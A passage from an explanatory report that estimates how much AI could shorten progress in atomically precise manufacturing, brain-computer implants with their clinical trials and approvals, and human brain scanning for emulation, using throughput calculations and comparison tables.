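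AI could also help a great deal with tool design. In CBN's work, the largest gains came from ideas, such as covering the surface with hydrogen or replacing one germanium atom with carbon. An AI could examine thousands of possible tools and reject most of them by calculation, although accuracy would be limited because precise quantum chemistry takes so much computation. Chemists would then have to synthesise the remaining candidates. CBN treats the data behind Blue and colleagues' work as intellectual property, so an outside AI developer would have little to train on, but the company could train a model on its own records.

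AI may help most at first with error correction. CBN's operators tell what has happened to a tool partly from changes in how its images look, and Blue and colleagues suggest that machine learning could classify them. A system that detected each failure immediately and could reverse it would allow much longer sequences, even if the success rate of each step did not improve.

None of this would get a single probe from 335 years to two days. For that, laboratories would need different equipment:

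- **Faster movement and imaging.** Specialised tunnelling microscopes can already take images at video rate. A builder would need that speed together with CBN's precision and cold, stable conditions.
- **Many probes working at once.** In the early 2000s, IBM put more than 1,000 probes on one chip to store data as tiny pits in plastic. Those pits were many atoms wide. For mechanosynthesis, every probe would need its own control to within a fraction of an atom, and a flat terrace large enough for the product. The terraces that CBN makes are mostly too small for the 100-nanometre cube.
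- **A supply of tools.** Each CBN molecule can donate its carbon only once, so the cube would use up 88 million of them. If each needs a patch of surface 100 nanometres wide to keep its images separate, they would fit on about one square millimetre. The tools for a single gram of diamond would cover about 250 square kilometres. A factory would have to reload its tools instead of throwing them away.

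AI could help design all of this equipment, but people or robots would have to build it and find out why the early versions failed. Each round of this precision engineering is likely to take months.

An electron beam can avoid some of these problems because it has no tip to wear out. Chemistry World's *Atomic manipulation enters the mesoscale as 40,000 atoms repositioned in single crystal* (2026) describes researchers using one to create 40,000 defects at chosen places in a crystal, about a thousand times as many changes as in the Oak Ridge lattice. But a beam like this rearranges atoms already in the crystal. It can't add new material and bond it into place, so it is better suited to modifying materials than to building machines.

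### What self-replication would change

Even Drexler's devices would be far too slow if there were only a few of them. Smalley calculated in 2001 that a machine placing a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to make about 30 grams of product. If each device placed a million atoms a second, a factory would need about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them to make a kilogram of diamond in under three hours, and that is too many to build one at a time.

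Drexler's answer is that the machinery would make more machinery. Starting from one device, it takes 52 doublings to reach 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>. At three days per doubling, the pace in the Effective Altruism Forum post, that would take about five months. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory could make the parts for another factory under outside control, which would be safer than using free-floating robots that copy themselves. The growth would be just as fast, for as long as the builders could supply raw materials and power and remove the waste heat.

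Self-replication would therefore remove the throughput limit almost completely, but only after someone had built the first machine that could copy itself. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined such a machine with about a billion atoms, which could copy itself in about 1,000 seconds. At the Oak Ridge pace, building the first one would take about 77,000 years. With 1,000 probes that each placed an atom every second, it would take 12 days. A team starting with probes would therefore first have to develop the faster, parallel equipment at the ordinary speed of engineering. The team would also need to repair nearly all errors. Even one uncorrected failure per million steps would leave 1,000 faults in a billion-atom machine, and nobody knows how many faults such a machine could tolerate.

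A forecast of one or two years therefore depends much less on how fast molecular factories could multiply than on how soon the first one could work. An AI that cut the time for the 52 doublings from five months to one would save only four months, whereas finding a way to skip the parallel probes might save many years.

Self-assembly is the most plausible way to skip them. Cells are full of molecular machines that build to a program. Ribosomes, which make proteins, add up to about 20 amino acids a second with only one error in every few thousand, and a bacterium can copy all its machinery in about 20 minutes. A laboratory that began with designed proteins could have trillions of machines from the start, and would be working in the area of molecular design where AI has done best. But it would have to get those soft machines to build stiff materials such as diamond to an atomic plan, which no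 known protein does.

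## Brain-computer interfaces, surgery and clinical trials

Brain implants are much further along than molecular machines. Companies have already put implants in dozens of people, so there is a record of how long each step took and which steps AI has shortened.

### From electrode to decoder

When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the voltage around it. An electrode within about a tenth of a millimetre can pick up this pulse, which lasts about a thousandth of a second and measures perhaps 100 microvolts, roughly 1/15,000 of the voltage of a torch battery. An amplifier strengthens the signal and a chip turns it into numbers. Software then counts the pulses on each electrode every few hundredths of a second. A decoder, usually a neural network, uses the counts to work out which movement or speech sound the person is attempting. To train the decoder, researchers ask the person to attempt known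 movements or sentences.

The implant has to discard most of what it records. Neuralink's has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, according to an online database entry, BCI Intel's *N1 Implant*. Sampling each electrode 20,000 times a second at 10 bits a sample would produce about 200 million bits a second, and a low-power Bluetooth link carries only one or two million. The implant therefore has to detect neurons' electrical pulses itself and send a summary. This processing produces heat, and engineers try not to warm the surrounding tissue by more than a degree or two. AI might find a better way to compress the data, but the implant would still have to stay within that heat limit.

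### The price of a clearer signal

Electrodes that penetrate the brain can record single neurons, but they damage some tissue. A thin film of electrodes on the brain's surface avoids that damage but records the combined activity of thousands of neurons.

Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, doesn't require opening the skull. A doctor threads a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through the jugular vein to a blood vessel near the part of the brain that controls movement. The investment research firm Sacra puts the procedure at about two hours, with patients home in a day or two. The tradeoff is a weaker signal, because the electrodes record through the vessel wall and can only go where there is a suitable vein. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (2026) reports in *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* that a 2025 preprint on ten recipients found stronger signals where the electrodes covered more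 of the movement area.

Ultrasound could avoid surgery entirely. Aleph, which is developing an ultrasound device, explains in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that sound waves scatter off red blood cells. This lets the company map blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. Aleph says the physics allows a million separate points across the brain. Each point would cover about 86,000 neurons on average, and blood flow lags behind neural activity by seconds, so the method looks unsuitable for following speech sound by sound. So far Aleph has published a detailed image of blood vessels through an intact skull, which is still far from reading an intention.

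Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It wants to combine ultrasound with molecules that sense neural activity. That might give a sharper signal, but the company would have to show that the molecules are safe inside a brain.

### Where the companies stand

The table shows the status of the main devices. The numbers of people aren't directly comparable, because some had the device for less than an hour during surgery for another reason and others have lived with it for years.

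| Device | Where it sits | Electrodes | People | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | In the brain | 1,024 | More than 30 | US pivotal trial allowed in November 2026 |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a vein | 16 | 10 with the first version | Enrolment for the second version paused |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the brain | 421 | 1 long-term by September 2026 | Early feasibility trial |
| Precision Layer 7 | On the brain's surface | 1,024 | 37 by April 2025, all temporary | US clearance for up to 30 days' use |
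| Neuracle NEO | On the membrane around the brain | 8 | About 30 in its main trial | Approved in China in March 2026 |
| Science Corporation PRIMA | Under the retina | 378 | 38 in its main trial | Applied for European approval in 2025 |

The Chinese device, NEO, was the first to win full approval. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (王, 2026) describes the first commercial operation, in July, on a man whose hand function had been impaired since a car accident ten years earlier. NEO reads his brain signals and drives an external device that helps his hand move. A second Chinese company, NeuroXess, has an implant that sits beneath the dura, the brain's outer membrane. Regulators chose it for faster review, also in July, according to *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026).

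In June, Synchron was preparing a pivotal trial of its brain implant for 2026, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). In November it paused enrollment in the trial of the implant's second version because of a problem with the lead, the wire that connects the electrodes to the electronics in the body. The company said it had found no safety hazard and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hadn't ordered the pause.

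Precision has mostly tested its film during brain surgery that patients needed anyway, and the 30-day clearance doesn't cover permanent use. The Biotech Times' *Precision Neuroscience appoints Nevro founder Alataris as president* (2026) reports that the company has since raised $250 million and hired executives to sell its products. Science Corporation's PRIMA stimulates the eye, rather than recording brain activity, to restore some central vision. A year after surgery, 26 of the 32 people tested could read at least two more lines of an eye chart.

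### What AI has already improved

Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, used a speech implant at home for two years. In 2023, surgeons at the University of California, Davis placed 256 electrodes in the brain area that controls his speech muscles. A neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model picks the most likely words. He can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026).

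The table compares his results with those from two earlier studies, each with one participant. The word error rate is the share of words that the system gets wrong.

| Team | Words per minute | Vocabulary | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California, San Francisco, 2021 | 15 | 50 | 26% |
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 125,000 | 24% |
| University of California, Davis, two years of home use | 56 | 125,000 | About 1% at best in formal tests |

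Natural conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so brain-computer interfaces still have plenty of room to get faster. Accuracy matters too, because a system that gets one word in four wrong is exhausting to use, while one error in a hundred words hardly matters.

AI accounts for only part of the improvement. The Stanford participant also had 256 electrodes, but half of them were in an area that turned out to carry little information about speech. Harrell also produced far more data to train on. A cleaner test of AI's contribution came when the Stanford team published its recordings and invited others to decode them. Within about a year, better software alone had cut the error rate by 40%, from 9.7% to 5.8%. The best entry did this mainly by running several decoders and having a language model combine their answers.

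Training has become quicker as well. After Harrell had practised for half an hour on his first day, his system got 99.6% of words right with a 50-word vocabulary. Neuralink's first British patient controlled a computer within hours of surgery, according to the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

Software can make up for broken hardware. In early 2024, some of the implant's threads pulled out of the brain of Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, leaving fewer working electrodes. *The Wall Street Journal* put the loss at about 85% of the threads. Newsio (2024) reports that Neuralink changed its recording algorithm and how it turned signals into cursor movements. Arbaugh was soon controlling the cursor faster than before.

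That rescue is probably the best evidence of what AI can do with a poor signal, but the lasting fix was surgical. Before the second operation, about six months later, Neuralink changed the procedure to limit how far the brain moved and to narrow the gap under the implant, and this time the threads stayed in place.

Synchron partnered with Nvidia to speed up decoding and used OpenAI's models to suggest replies for patients to pick from, but neither could fix the lead. Huxiu (虎嗅网) concludes that AI can make better use of a limited signal but can't fully replace one that the electrodes never collected.

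### Building the implant and watching the tissue

Flexible electrodes are made much like computer chips. Technicians coat a wafer with a thin layer of plastic, lay down metal tracks, seal them under more plastic, open a window over each contact and peel the film off. They then join hundreds of tracks to a chip and seal everything against salty fluid. A batch typically takes weeks. An AI could choose better shapes and spot defects, which would cut the number of batches, but technicians would still have to fabricate each new design.

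Animal studies are slower because they have to show what happens over time. The brain reacts to an electrode as it would to an injury. Immune cells gather and scar tissue forms, which can push neurons away from the metal. The brain also moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath, so a stiff electrode keeps rubbing against the tissue. Tests of a permanent implant commonly follow animals for six months or more, and changing the material can mean starting again.

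The FDA rejected Neuralink's 2022 application for a human trial partly over concerns that the implant's threads might migrate in the brain. According to RTTNews' *Elon Musk's Neuralink Gets FDA Approval For Human Trials*, the agency also asked about the battery and about removing the device without damaging tissue. Neuralink got permission in 2023, and within weeks of the first operation the threads moved out of the brain rather than deeper into it. Neither animal tests nor the FDA's review had prevented this. A good simulation might have, but it would have needed measurements of how far a human brain shifts after this kind of surgery.

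Surgical capacity hardly affects a trial with a few dozen participants, but it would matter a great deal for a consumer product. The United States has roughly 4,000 neurosurgeons, and each trains for seven years after medical school. If 1,000 of them did two implants a week, they would treat about 100,000 people a year and need ten years to reach a million. Robots could raise that limit, as could a device like Synchron's, which more kinds of specialist could insert.

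### Why a ten-year lifetime takes about ten years to prove

Nathan Copeland, who is paralysed from the chest down, had electrodes implanted in Pittsburgh in 2015 and was still using them a decade later. But in a 2013 review of 78 electrode arrays in 27 monkeys, the arrays recorded for only about 387 days on average. More than half of the failures came within a year, and the most common cause was mechanical, usually the connector. Synchron's trouble with a lead fits that pattern.

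Paradromics reported in October 2026 that its electrodes had recorded stably in two sheep for more than four years, and in six others for nearly two years. This is encouraging, but results from two animals are very weak evidence of reliability. Even if 78% of such implants failed within four years, there would be a 5% chance that both of these would last.

Adding more subjects only partly makes up for a shorter trial. Suppose 300 people have an implant for a year and none fails. The company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% fail in the first year. If the risk stayed constant, at least 90% would last a decade. But moisture might seep through a seal so slowly that every device fails in its sixth year, and following 300 people for one year would not reveal it.

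Engineers try to get around this by running devices hot. Many chemical reactions go about twice as fast for each 10°C rise, so

ageing speed-up = 2<sup>(test temperature − 37)/10</sup>

If ageing speeds up by a factor of two for every 10°C, a device in salt water at 87°C would age 32 times as fast as in the body and reach a nominal ten years in under four months. If the true factor is 1.8, the same test covers only about six years, and if it is 2.2, about sixteen. Heat can also cause failures that would never occur at body temperature. Some laboratories add hydrogen peroxide to imitate the chemicals that immune cells release, but the test still leaves out the effects of scar tissue, the pulse and head movements.

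Machines can bend a wire millions of times in weeks, which reproduces some of the movement it would undergo in the body. Even so, the medical device company Medtronic had to withdraw its Sprint Fidelis heart leads in 2007 because they were fracturing in patients. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 in three years.

Researchers could also save time by using a surrogate measure, an early sign that predicts the late result. For an electrode, this might be its electrical resistance or how clearly pulses stand out from the noise. AI could be very good at finding such signs. But to trust one, researchers need old implants whose outcomes they know, and Tu notes that data from retrieved devices are limited. The BrainGate trials, a long-running American research programme, had accumulated 12,203 days of experience in 14 people by 2021, or about 33 implant-years in 17 calendar years. A surrogate that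 worked for BrainGate's stiff silicon needles might also fail for flexible threads.

Regulators can grant a first approval on a year or two of data, rather than ten, and ask the company to keep collecting data afterwards. Severely paralysed patients may reasonably accept an implant on that evidence, but a healthy person considering one would have more reason to wait.

### How long trials and approvals take

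Official review takes less time than people tend to assume. The FDA has 30 days to respond to an application for a human trial of a risky device. Its target for deciding whether a device can be sold is 180 days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel, not counting time spent waiting for the company's answers. Medical Device Developments' *Neuralink gets FDA breakthrough status for speech restoration technology* reports that the FDA has also given Neuralink's speech implant "breakthrough" status. This brings more contact with reviewers and priority in the queue.

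Following patients takes longer. Neuralink's first US trial has an 18-month main phase, followed by about five years of further checks. U-M Health plans to follow the first Paradromics participant for six years. Neuralink's new pivotal trial will assess people for up to 24 months, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026), a machine-written news summary. If Neuralink took a year to implant everyone, the last two-year results would arrive in late 2029, thirteen years after its founding. The company could apply for approval sooner if the FDA accepted earlier results.

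The gaps between steps added up for Paradromics, which took a year to get from a brief test of its device to a long-term implant, and then three months to decode speech. It tested the device during epilepsy surgery in June 2025, as Medical Design Development's *Neuralink Rival Paradromics Completes First Human Brain Implant* describes, got permission for a trial that November and did its first long-term implant in June 2026. By September, it was reporting real-time speech, including a phone call between the participant and her grandchildren.

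China has moved faster, approving NEO 29 months after its first patient in October 2023. NEO is also less invasive, with eight electrodes that do not touch the brain, so regulators had less to worry about. Even Gestala, a Chinese ultrasound company that avoids surgery, expects to wait. It was about six months old in July 2026 and is aiming for registration in the first half of 2028, its founder told 钱 (2026), in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车*.

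### How quickly recordings are growing

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found from 56 studies spanning five decades that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Growth seems to have sped up since for electrical recording, where going from about 300 neurons in 2008 to about 4,000 in 2025 would be a doubling every four and a half years. In 2022, Anne Urai and colleagues updated the trend and included optical methods, which had recorded about a million neurons in a mouse. But those methods need a window in the skull and neurons that glow when active, which usually means altering their genes.

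Going from 4,000 neurons to all 86 billion in a human brain would take about 24 doublings, which is 180 years at the older pace and 110 at the newer one. If AI made progress ten times as fast, it would still take 11 to 18 years, and heat and the volume of the wires would probably force engineers to find another method long before then.

Neuralink is planning for much faster growth. In 2025 it set a goal of more than 25,000 channels per implant by 2028, which would mean doubling every eight months. Adding channels is easier than recording more neurons, since an electrode may pick up several neurons or none.

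### Whether people could use a faster link

Recording from more neurons may not do much to help someone communicate. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. A skilled typist manages 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. Each character carries only about one bit, because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister got similar figures for people playing video games and memorising a scrambled Rubik's cube. The senses take in around a billion bits a second.

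If Zheng and Meister are right, a healthy person would gain little from a high-bandwidth implant for sending thoughts. They suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead. By their measure, Harrell's 56 words a minute come to about 4.7 bits a second, and ordinary speech to about 12.5. A perfect speech implant would therefore be less than three times as fast as Harrell's, which would help him greatly but be of no benefit to someone who can already talk.

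Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits a second. They argued that typing and puzzles measure deliberate choices and leave out the continuous muscle control that keeps a person upright or guides a hand around an obstacle. This is a good point for prosthetic limbs, where an implant might usefully control dozens of joints at once, but it gives little support to the idea that people could converse faster with a computer.

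Paradromics has reported more than 200 bits a second from its device in tests that decoded which tones sheep were hearing. This rate measures how much the electrodes can pick up, while the limit Zheng and Meister describe is on how much a person can decide to send.

A better reply is that some uses don't depend on deliberate output. An implant could detect the start of a seizure, restore sight or record activity for a brain emulation, and all of these could use far more than 10 bits a second. AI also lets people communicate more with each deliberate bit, since they can choose a whole suggested reply with a couple of bits. But this helps people with slow interfaces most, so it weakens the case for replacing a keyboard with a surgical implant.

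### How much time AI could remove

The table gives rough estimates for a new penetrating implant for paralysed patients, starting from a working prototype. The right-hand column assumes that AI can do all the design, analysis and paperwork almost instantly and as well as the best experts, but that people still do the surgery and regulators still want a year of follow-up in each trial.

| Step | Without AI | With AI | What still takes time |
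|---|---|---|---|
| Final design, manufacture and bench tests | 24 months | 9 months | Making batches and ageing them |
| Animal safety studies | 18 months | 12 months | Watching the tissue |
| Permission for a human trial | 6 months | 3 months | Review and further tests |
| Early feasibility trial | 30 months | 21 months | Cautious enrolment, then a year of follow-up |
| Pivotal trial | 30 months | 18 months | Operations, then a year of follow-up |
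| Approval | 12 months | 6 months | Review and factory inspections |
| **Total** | **10 years** | **5.75 years** | |

AI cuts the time by a little over 40%, which makes the path about 1.7 times as fast. Smarter AI would barely change this. If the FDA wanted two years of follow-up in the pivotal trial, both totals would rise by a year.

The table leaves out setbacks, where AI might help more. A fault that appears in patients can send a company back to laboratory and animal testing, which might add two years. If half of projects suffer one such setback and AI halves that risk, it saves another six months on average.

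Regulators could save more time. The last three steps take 72 months without AI and 45 with it, and NEO completed the equivalent in 29. An AI-designed device as simple as NEO, with an equally quick regulator, could go from prototype to approval in about four and a half years. A more invasive implant would come closer to that figure if its pivotal trial could start before the feasibility trial had finished its follow-up, but more patients would then receive the implant before anyone knew how the first patients had fared after a year.

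## Scanning a human brain

Implant trials are slow partly because doctors have to monitor living patients for years. Brain emulation avoids that wait, since researchers would scan the brain after death. But scanning destroys the brain, so researchers couldn't go back to take a measurement they later found they needed.

### Wiring and rules

Emulating a particular brain requires knowing how its 86 billion neurons connect and how strong each connection is. It also requires knowing how neurons respond to their inputs and change with experience.

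A detailed estimate from 2026, made with an AI model's help, assumes that a human brain has 170 trillion synapses. That may be low, because Zanichelli and colleagues give 164 trillion for the neocortex alone. At about 100 bits per synapse, a record of the wiring would take up roughly two petabytes. That is an ordinary amount of data for a large company to store, and the difficulty is extracting it from the tissue.

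Research on small animals shows how much a model can predict from wiring alone. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the fruit fly's brain from its connectome. They used a simple standard equation for the neurons and fitted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model got 91% of 164 predictions about feeding and grooming right, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu.

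Results from the worm *C. elegans* are less encouraging. Researchers published the wiring of its 300 neurons in 1986, but nobody has built a full emulation yet. A team stimulated neurons in the worm's head and recorded the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't flow as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond the synapse.

### Slicing the brain for electron microscopes

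Nearly all existing connectomes come from electron microscopy, which works like this:

1. Researchers preserve the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place, then stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make cell membranes visible.
2. They cut the tissue into sections about 30 nanometres thick. One millimetre of brain gives about 33,000 sections.
3. A microscope scans each section with electrons. The fastest models split the beam into 91 smaller ones that work in parallel.
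4. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from section to section and marks the synapses. People then correct its mistakes.

To see synapses clearly, the images need voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres wide. A cubic millimetre contains 10<sup>15</sup> of these, and a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres contains 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Allowing for downtime, a 91-beam microscope can scan up to 200 million voxels a second:

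1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> ÷ (2 × 10<sup>8</sup> per second) = 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> seconds ≈ 190,000 years

Scanning one human brain in a year would therefore take 190,000 microscopes. The same calculation gives about 80 microscope-years for a mouse brain, close to the Wellcome Trust's figure of 100. Zanichelli and colleagues put the real speed at 100 to 200 million voxels a second, so a human brain could need twice as many microscopes.

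The 2026 estimate of the cost is around $100 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues say one instrument costs $0.5–10 million, and three to five years of maintenance costs about as much again. If each instrument ran for four years, the scan would need 47,500 of them and cost between $48 billion and $950 billion. The $100 billion figure therefore assumes fairly cheap instruments.

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry. Two synapses that look the same can contain different receptor proteins and respond differently to the same signal.

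### Making the tissue bigger

Ordinary light microscopes can't separate details closer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue:

1. Researchers cut preserved tissue into slices 50–70 micrometres thick and form a gel inside them that attaches to the proteins.
2. They loosen the tissue so that it can stretch.
3. They add water, and the gel swells like the filling of a nappy, pulling the proteins apart evenly.
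4. They form new gels inside the swollen one and expand it again, until the tissue is 16 to 24 times as wide as before.
5. They dye all the proteins to show the shapes of cells, use antibodies to mark particular proteins, and photograph the result with a light microscope.

The process takes four to five days. A whole human brain enlarged 16 times in each direction would fill about five cubic metres.

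In 2025, a team using a version called LICONN imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of mouse brain in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would image about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year, so a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. This is slower than electron microscopy, but each light microscope costs a few hundred thousand dollars instead of millions. Other light microscopes capture voxels 56 times as fast, which would cut the total to 16,000 microscope-years.

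| Method | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, 91 beams | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy, LICONN's speed | 370 microscope-years | 900,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy, faster optics | 7 microscope-years | 16,000 microscope-years |

The last row is a projection. The faster microscopes have so far imaged tissue at too low a resolution to trace every neuron, and nobody has combined them with tissue prepared as LICONN requires. Extra rounds of staining to identify more proteins would also multiply the imaging time.

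Preparing the tissue may be harder than the 2026 estimate assumes. It divides the brain into 1.2 million cubes, each a millimetre wide, and allows 1.5 to 2.5 hours of handling per cube. With overheads, that is a year's work for 1,000 to 2,000 people. But Zanichelli and colleagues' protocol uses slices no more than 70 micrometres thick. Chemicals soak into tissue by diffusion, which takes four times as long when the thickness doubles, so a millimetre cube could take 200 to 400 times as long to soak as one of these slices. Cutting the cubes into thin slices would avoid the wait but leave 14 to 20 times as many pieces to handle. AI might well design a better chemical process, though chemists would have to test it on real tissue.

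X-rays can pass through thicker samples. A group of laboratories in Asia and Australia plans to use them to image a whole human brain and has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute. At that speed, one machine would take a little over two years to scan the brain. The scan is this fast because its voxels are 300 nanometres wide, so there are 27,000 times fewer of them than with 10-nanometre voxels, but individual synapses aren't visible at this resolution.

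### What a scan would cost per neuron

The 16,000 faster microscopes would cost about $4 billion at current prices, or 5 cents per neuron. Recent zebrafish projects spent about $100 per neuron on the whole process, from preparing the tissue to correcting the map. At that rate, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion.

The price is falling quickly. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, or $86 billion for a human brain. Schons similarly expects the first human connectome to cost about $100 billion and later ones tens of billions. Bringing the total down to $1 billion would require a cost of about one cent per neuron. These estimates suggest that the $4 billion would pay for the microscopes but not for a finished map.

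### The largest maps so far

The newest complete map covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The Janelia research campus, Google and partners made it, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that it contains 166,700 neurons. An earlier map by the FlyWire consortium covers a female fly's brain.

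| Animal | What researchers have mapped | Neurons | State of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly | Whole brain | 139,255 | Proofread |
| Male fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Proofread |
| Mouse | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread by 2025 |
| Human | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | About 16,000 cells | 104 cells proofread at release in 2024 |

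The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. An American programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to be ready to map a whole one by 2033.

A smaller project may be more useful for emulation. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish as it behaved, then scanned its brain, so they can compare each neuron's activity with its connections. Schons writes that the project took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million, and that the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

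### How AI changed the bottleneck

Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake, breaking one neuron into pieces or joining two neurons together. Even rare mistakes add up, because a nerve fibre running straight through a millimetre of tissue crosses 33,000 sections. If the software followed the fibre correctly from one section to the next 99.99% of the time, it would trace the whole millimetre without a mistake only about 4% of the time.

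In an early fly project, tracing each neuron by hand took 11.2 hours. By 2021, software did the first pass and people spent only 19 minutes on each neuron. Human tissue is harder, and experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people.

In 2025, Google researchers reported that an AI system called PATHFINDER had made proofreading 84 times as productive. It learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of corrected examples, and it rejects joins that would produce an implausible shape. The same improvement would reduce the proofreading time for a human brain to 3.6 billion hours.

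The true figure is probably higher, because the human sample was a thin slab in which most neurons were cut off at the edges. Correcting just the nearby branches of one mouse neuron can take 40 hours. Estimating by volume is safer. Schons reports that proofreading with PATHFINDER covers about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 people working for a year. A human brain would take 18 billion hours, or nine million people working for a year.

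AI has therefore made a mouse connectome practical, but proofreading a human one would need roughly another thousandfold improvement. That seems achievable, because the work is done entirely on computers and every correction gives the software another example to learn from. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a tool that needs no special training and cuts manual proofreading time by a third.

Examples from human tissue are still scarce, however. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (2026) uses a test set of 101,929 proofreading decisions, but only about 5% come from human tissue, and only 60 involve human neurons that the software had wrongly joined.

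Another approach is to make neurons easier to tell apart. The research organisation E11 Bio uses viruses to give each neuron its own combination of proteins, which antibodies reveal as a colour code. If a section is lost or damaged, researchers can still use the code to match the pieces of a neuron on either side. But the viruses have to infect neurons while the brain is alive, and one of the best viruses so far reaches only 5–20% of brain cells. That makes the method much more practical for mice than for people.

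Tracing needs only modest computing. Depending on the method, it would take about 30 to 3,000 years on a single H100 chip, so 10,000 chips could finish within four months. If AI also does the proofreading, the remaining work is mostly chemistry, microscopy and animal testing.

### Synapses that keep changing

A wiring map records the brain at one moment, but a living brain keeps changing. A synapse can strengthen or weaken for a fraction of a second after a burst of signals. Other changes in strength build up over minutes to hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days to weeks. These changes, together called plasticity, are how a brain learns.

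Most brain models leave out the slower changes in the brain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a demonstration by the company Eon Systems in which a model of a fly's brain made a simulated body walk and groom itself. The model can't form memories. An emulated person with the same limitation might hold a conversation for a few minutes but wouldn't learn anything from it.

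The slower rules by which synapses change are hard to measure because a detailed scan destroys the synapse. Researchers can see its state at one moment but not how it would have changed over the next hour. They can use microscopes to follow some synapses in a living animal for weeks, but only near the surface of the brain and without most of the molecular detail.

Researchers could grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them at a chosen moment and examine them. By repeating this with many similar neurons, they could piece together how a synapse changes. In the 2026 estimate, each measurement costs $30–100, so a million would cost up to $100 million and a hundred million up to $10 billion. More dishes would produce more data, but the neurons would still take one to three months to mature.

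Nobody knows how many measurements would be enough. Researchers worked out a classic rule for one type of synapse from around a hundred recordings, but nobody has tried to learn the full set of rules for even one type of neuron. Neurons in a dish also lack sleep and the body's hormones, both of which affect memory.

Simulating the molecules would avoid the wait. In 2025, Bartol and colleagues simulated about 1,000 molecules in a single dendritic spine, a tiny bump on a neuron where it receives signals. Simulating ten seconds of activity took roughly 2,400 processor-hours. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more chemical reactions, so a useful simulation might need 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computing.

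According to the 2026 estimate, simulation costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as an experiment, though the prices it uses allow a wider range, from about 200 to 67,000 times. A simulation records every molecule at every moment, so one simulation might replace 10 to 100 experiments. Better AI could help most with simulation, because it could find cheaper methods but can't make neurons mature faster. Researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

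Small errors in the rules could have large effects. Benzodiazepines, a common class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories while leaving people able to talk and walk. An emulation with such errors might similarly seem normal at first, then become less and less like the person it was meant to reproduce.

### How long it would take after superhuman AI

The 2026 estimate also works out how long emulation would take if superhuman AI already existed. It assumes that AI makes tracing and proofreading almost free, that the project has about $10 billion for equipment, and that these steps have to happen mostly in order:

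| Step | Fast | Slow | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules | 3 months | 12 months | Two to four batches of maturing neurons |
| Test on mice | 2 months | 4 months | Scanning a mouse, checking its emulation and fixing faults |
| Scan a human brain | 2 months | 4 months | Preparing the tissue and imaging it |
| **Total** | **7 months** | **20 months** | |

The fast estimate is rounded to six months, which would require some steps to overlap, and the more realistic estimate is more than a year. The mouse test has to come first because a mistake with a human brain would be permanent. If researchers left out a protein that turned out to matter, they would need another brain.

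The fast case also depends on a laboratory having 96,000 microscopes, enough to do 16,000 microscope-years of imaging in two months. By the same estimate, the world now produces a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. Factories would have to deliver nearly all of the 96,000 within about five months, while other teams were still growing neurons and testing mice. With 16,000 microscopes, the scan would take a year and the fast case would take 17 months in total.

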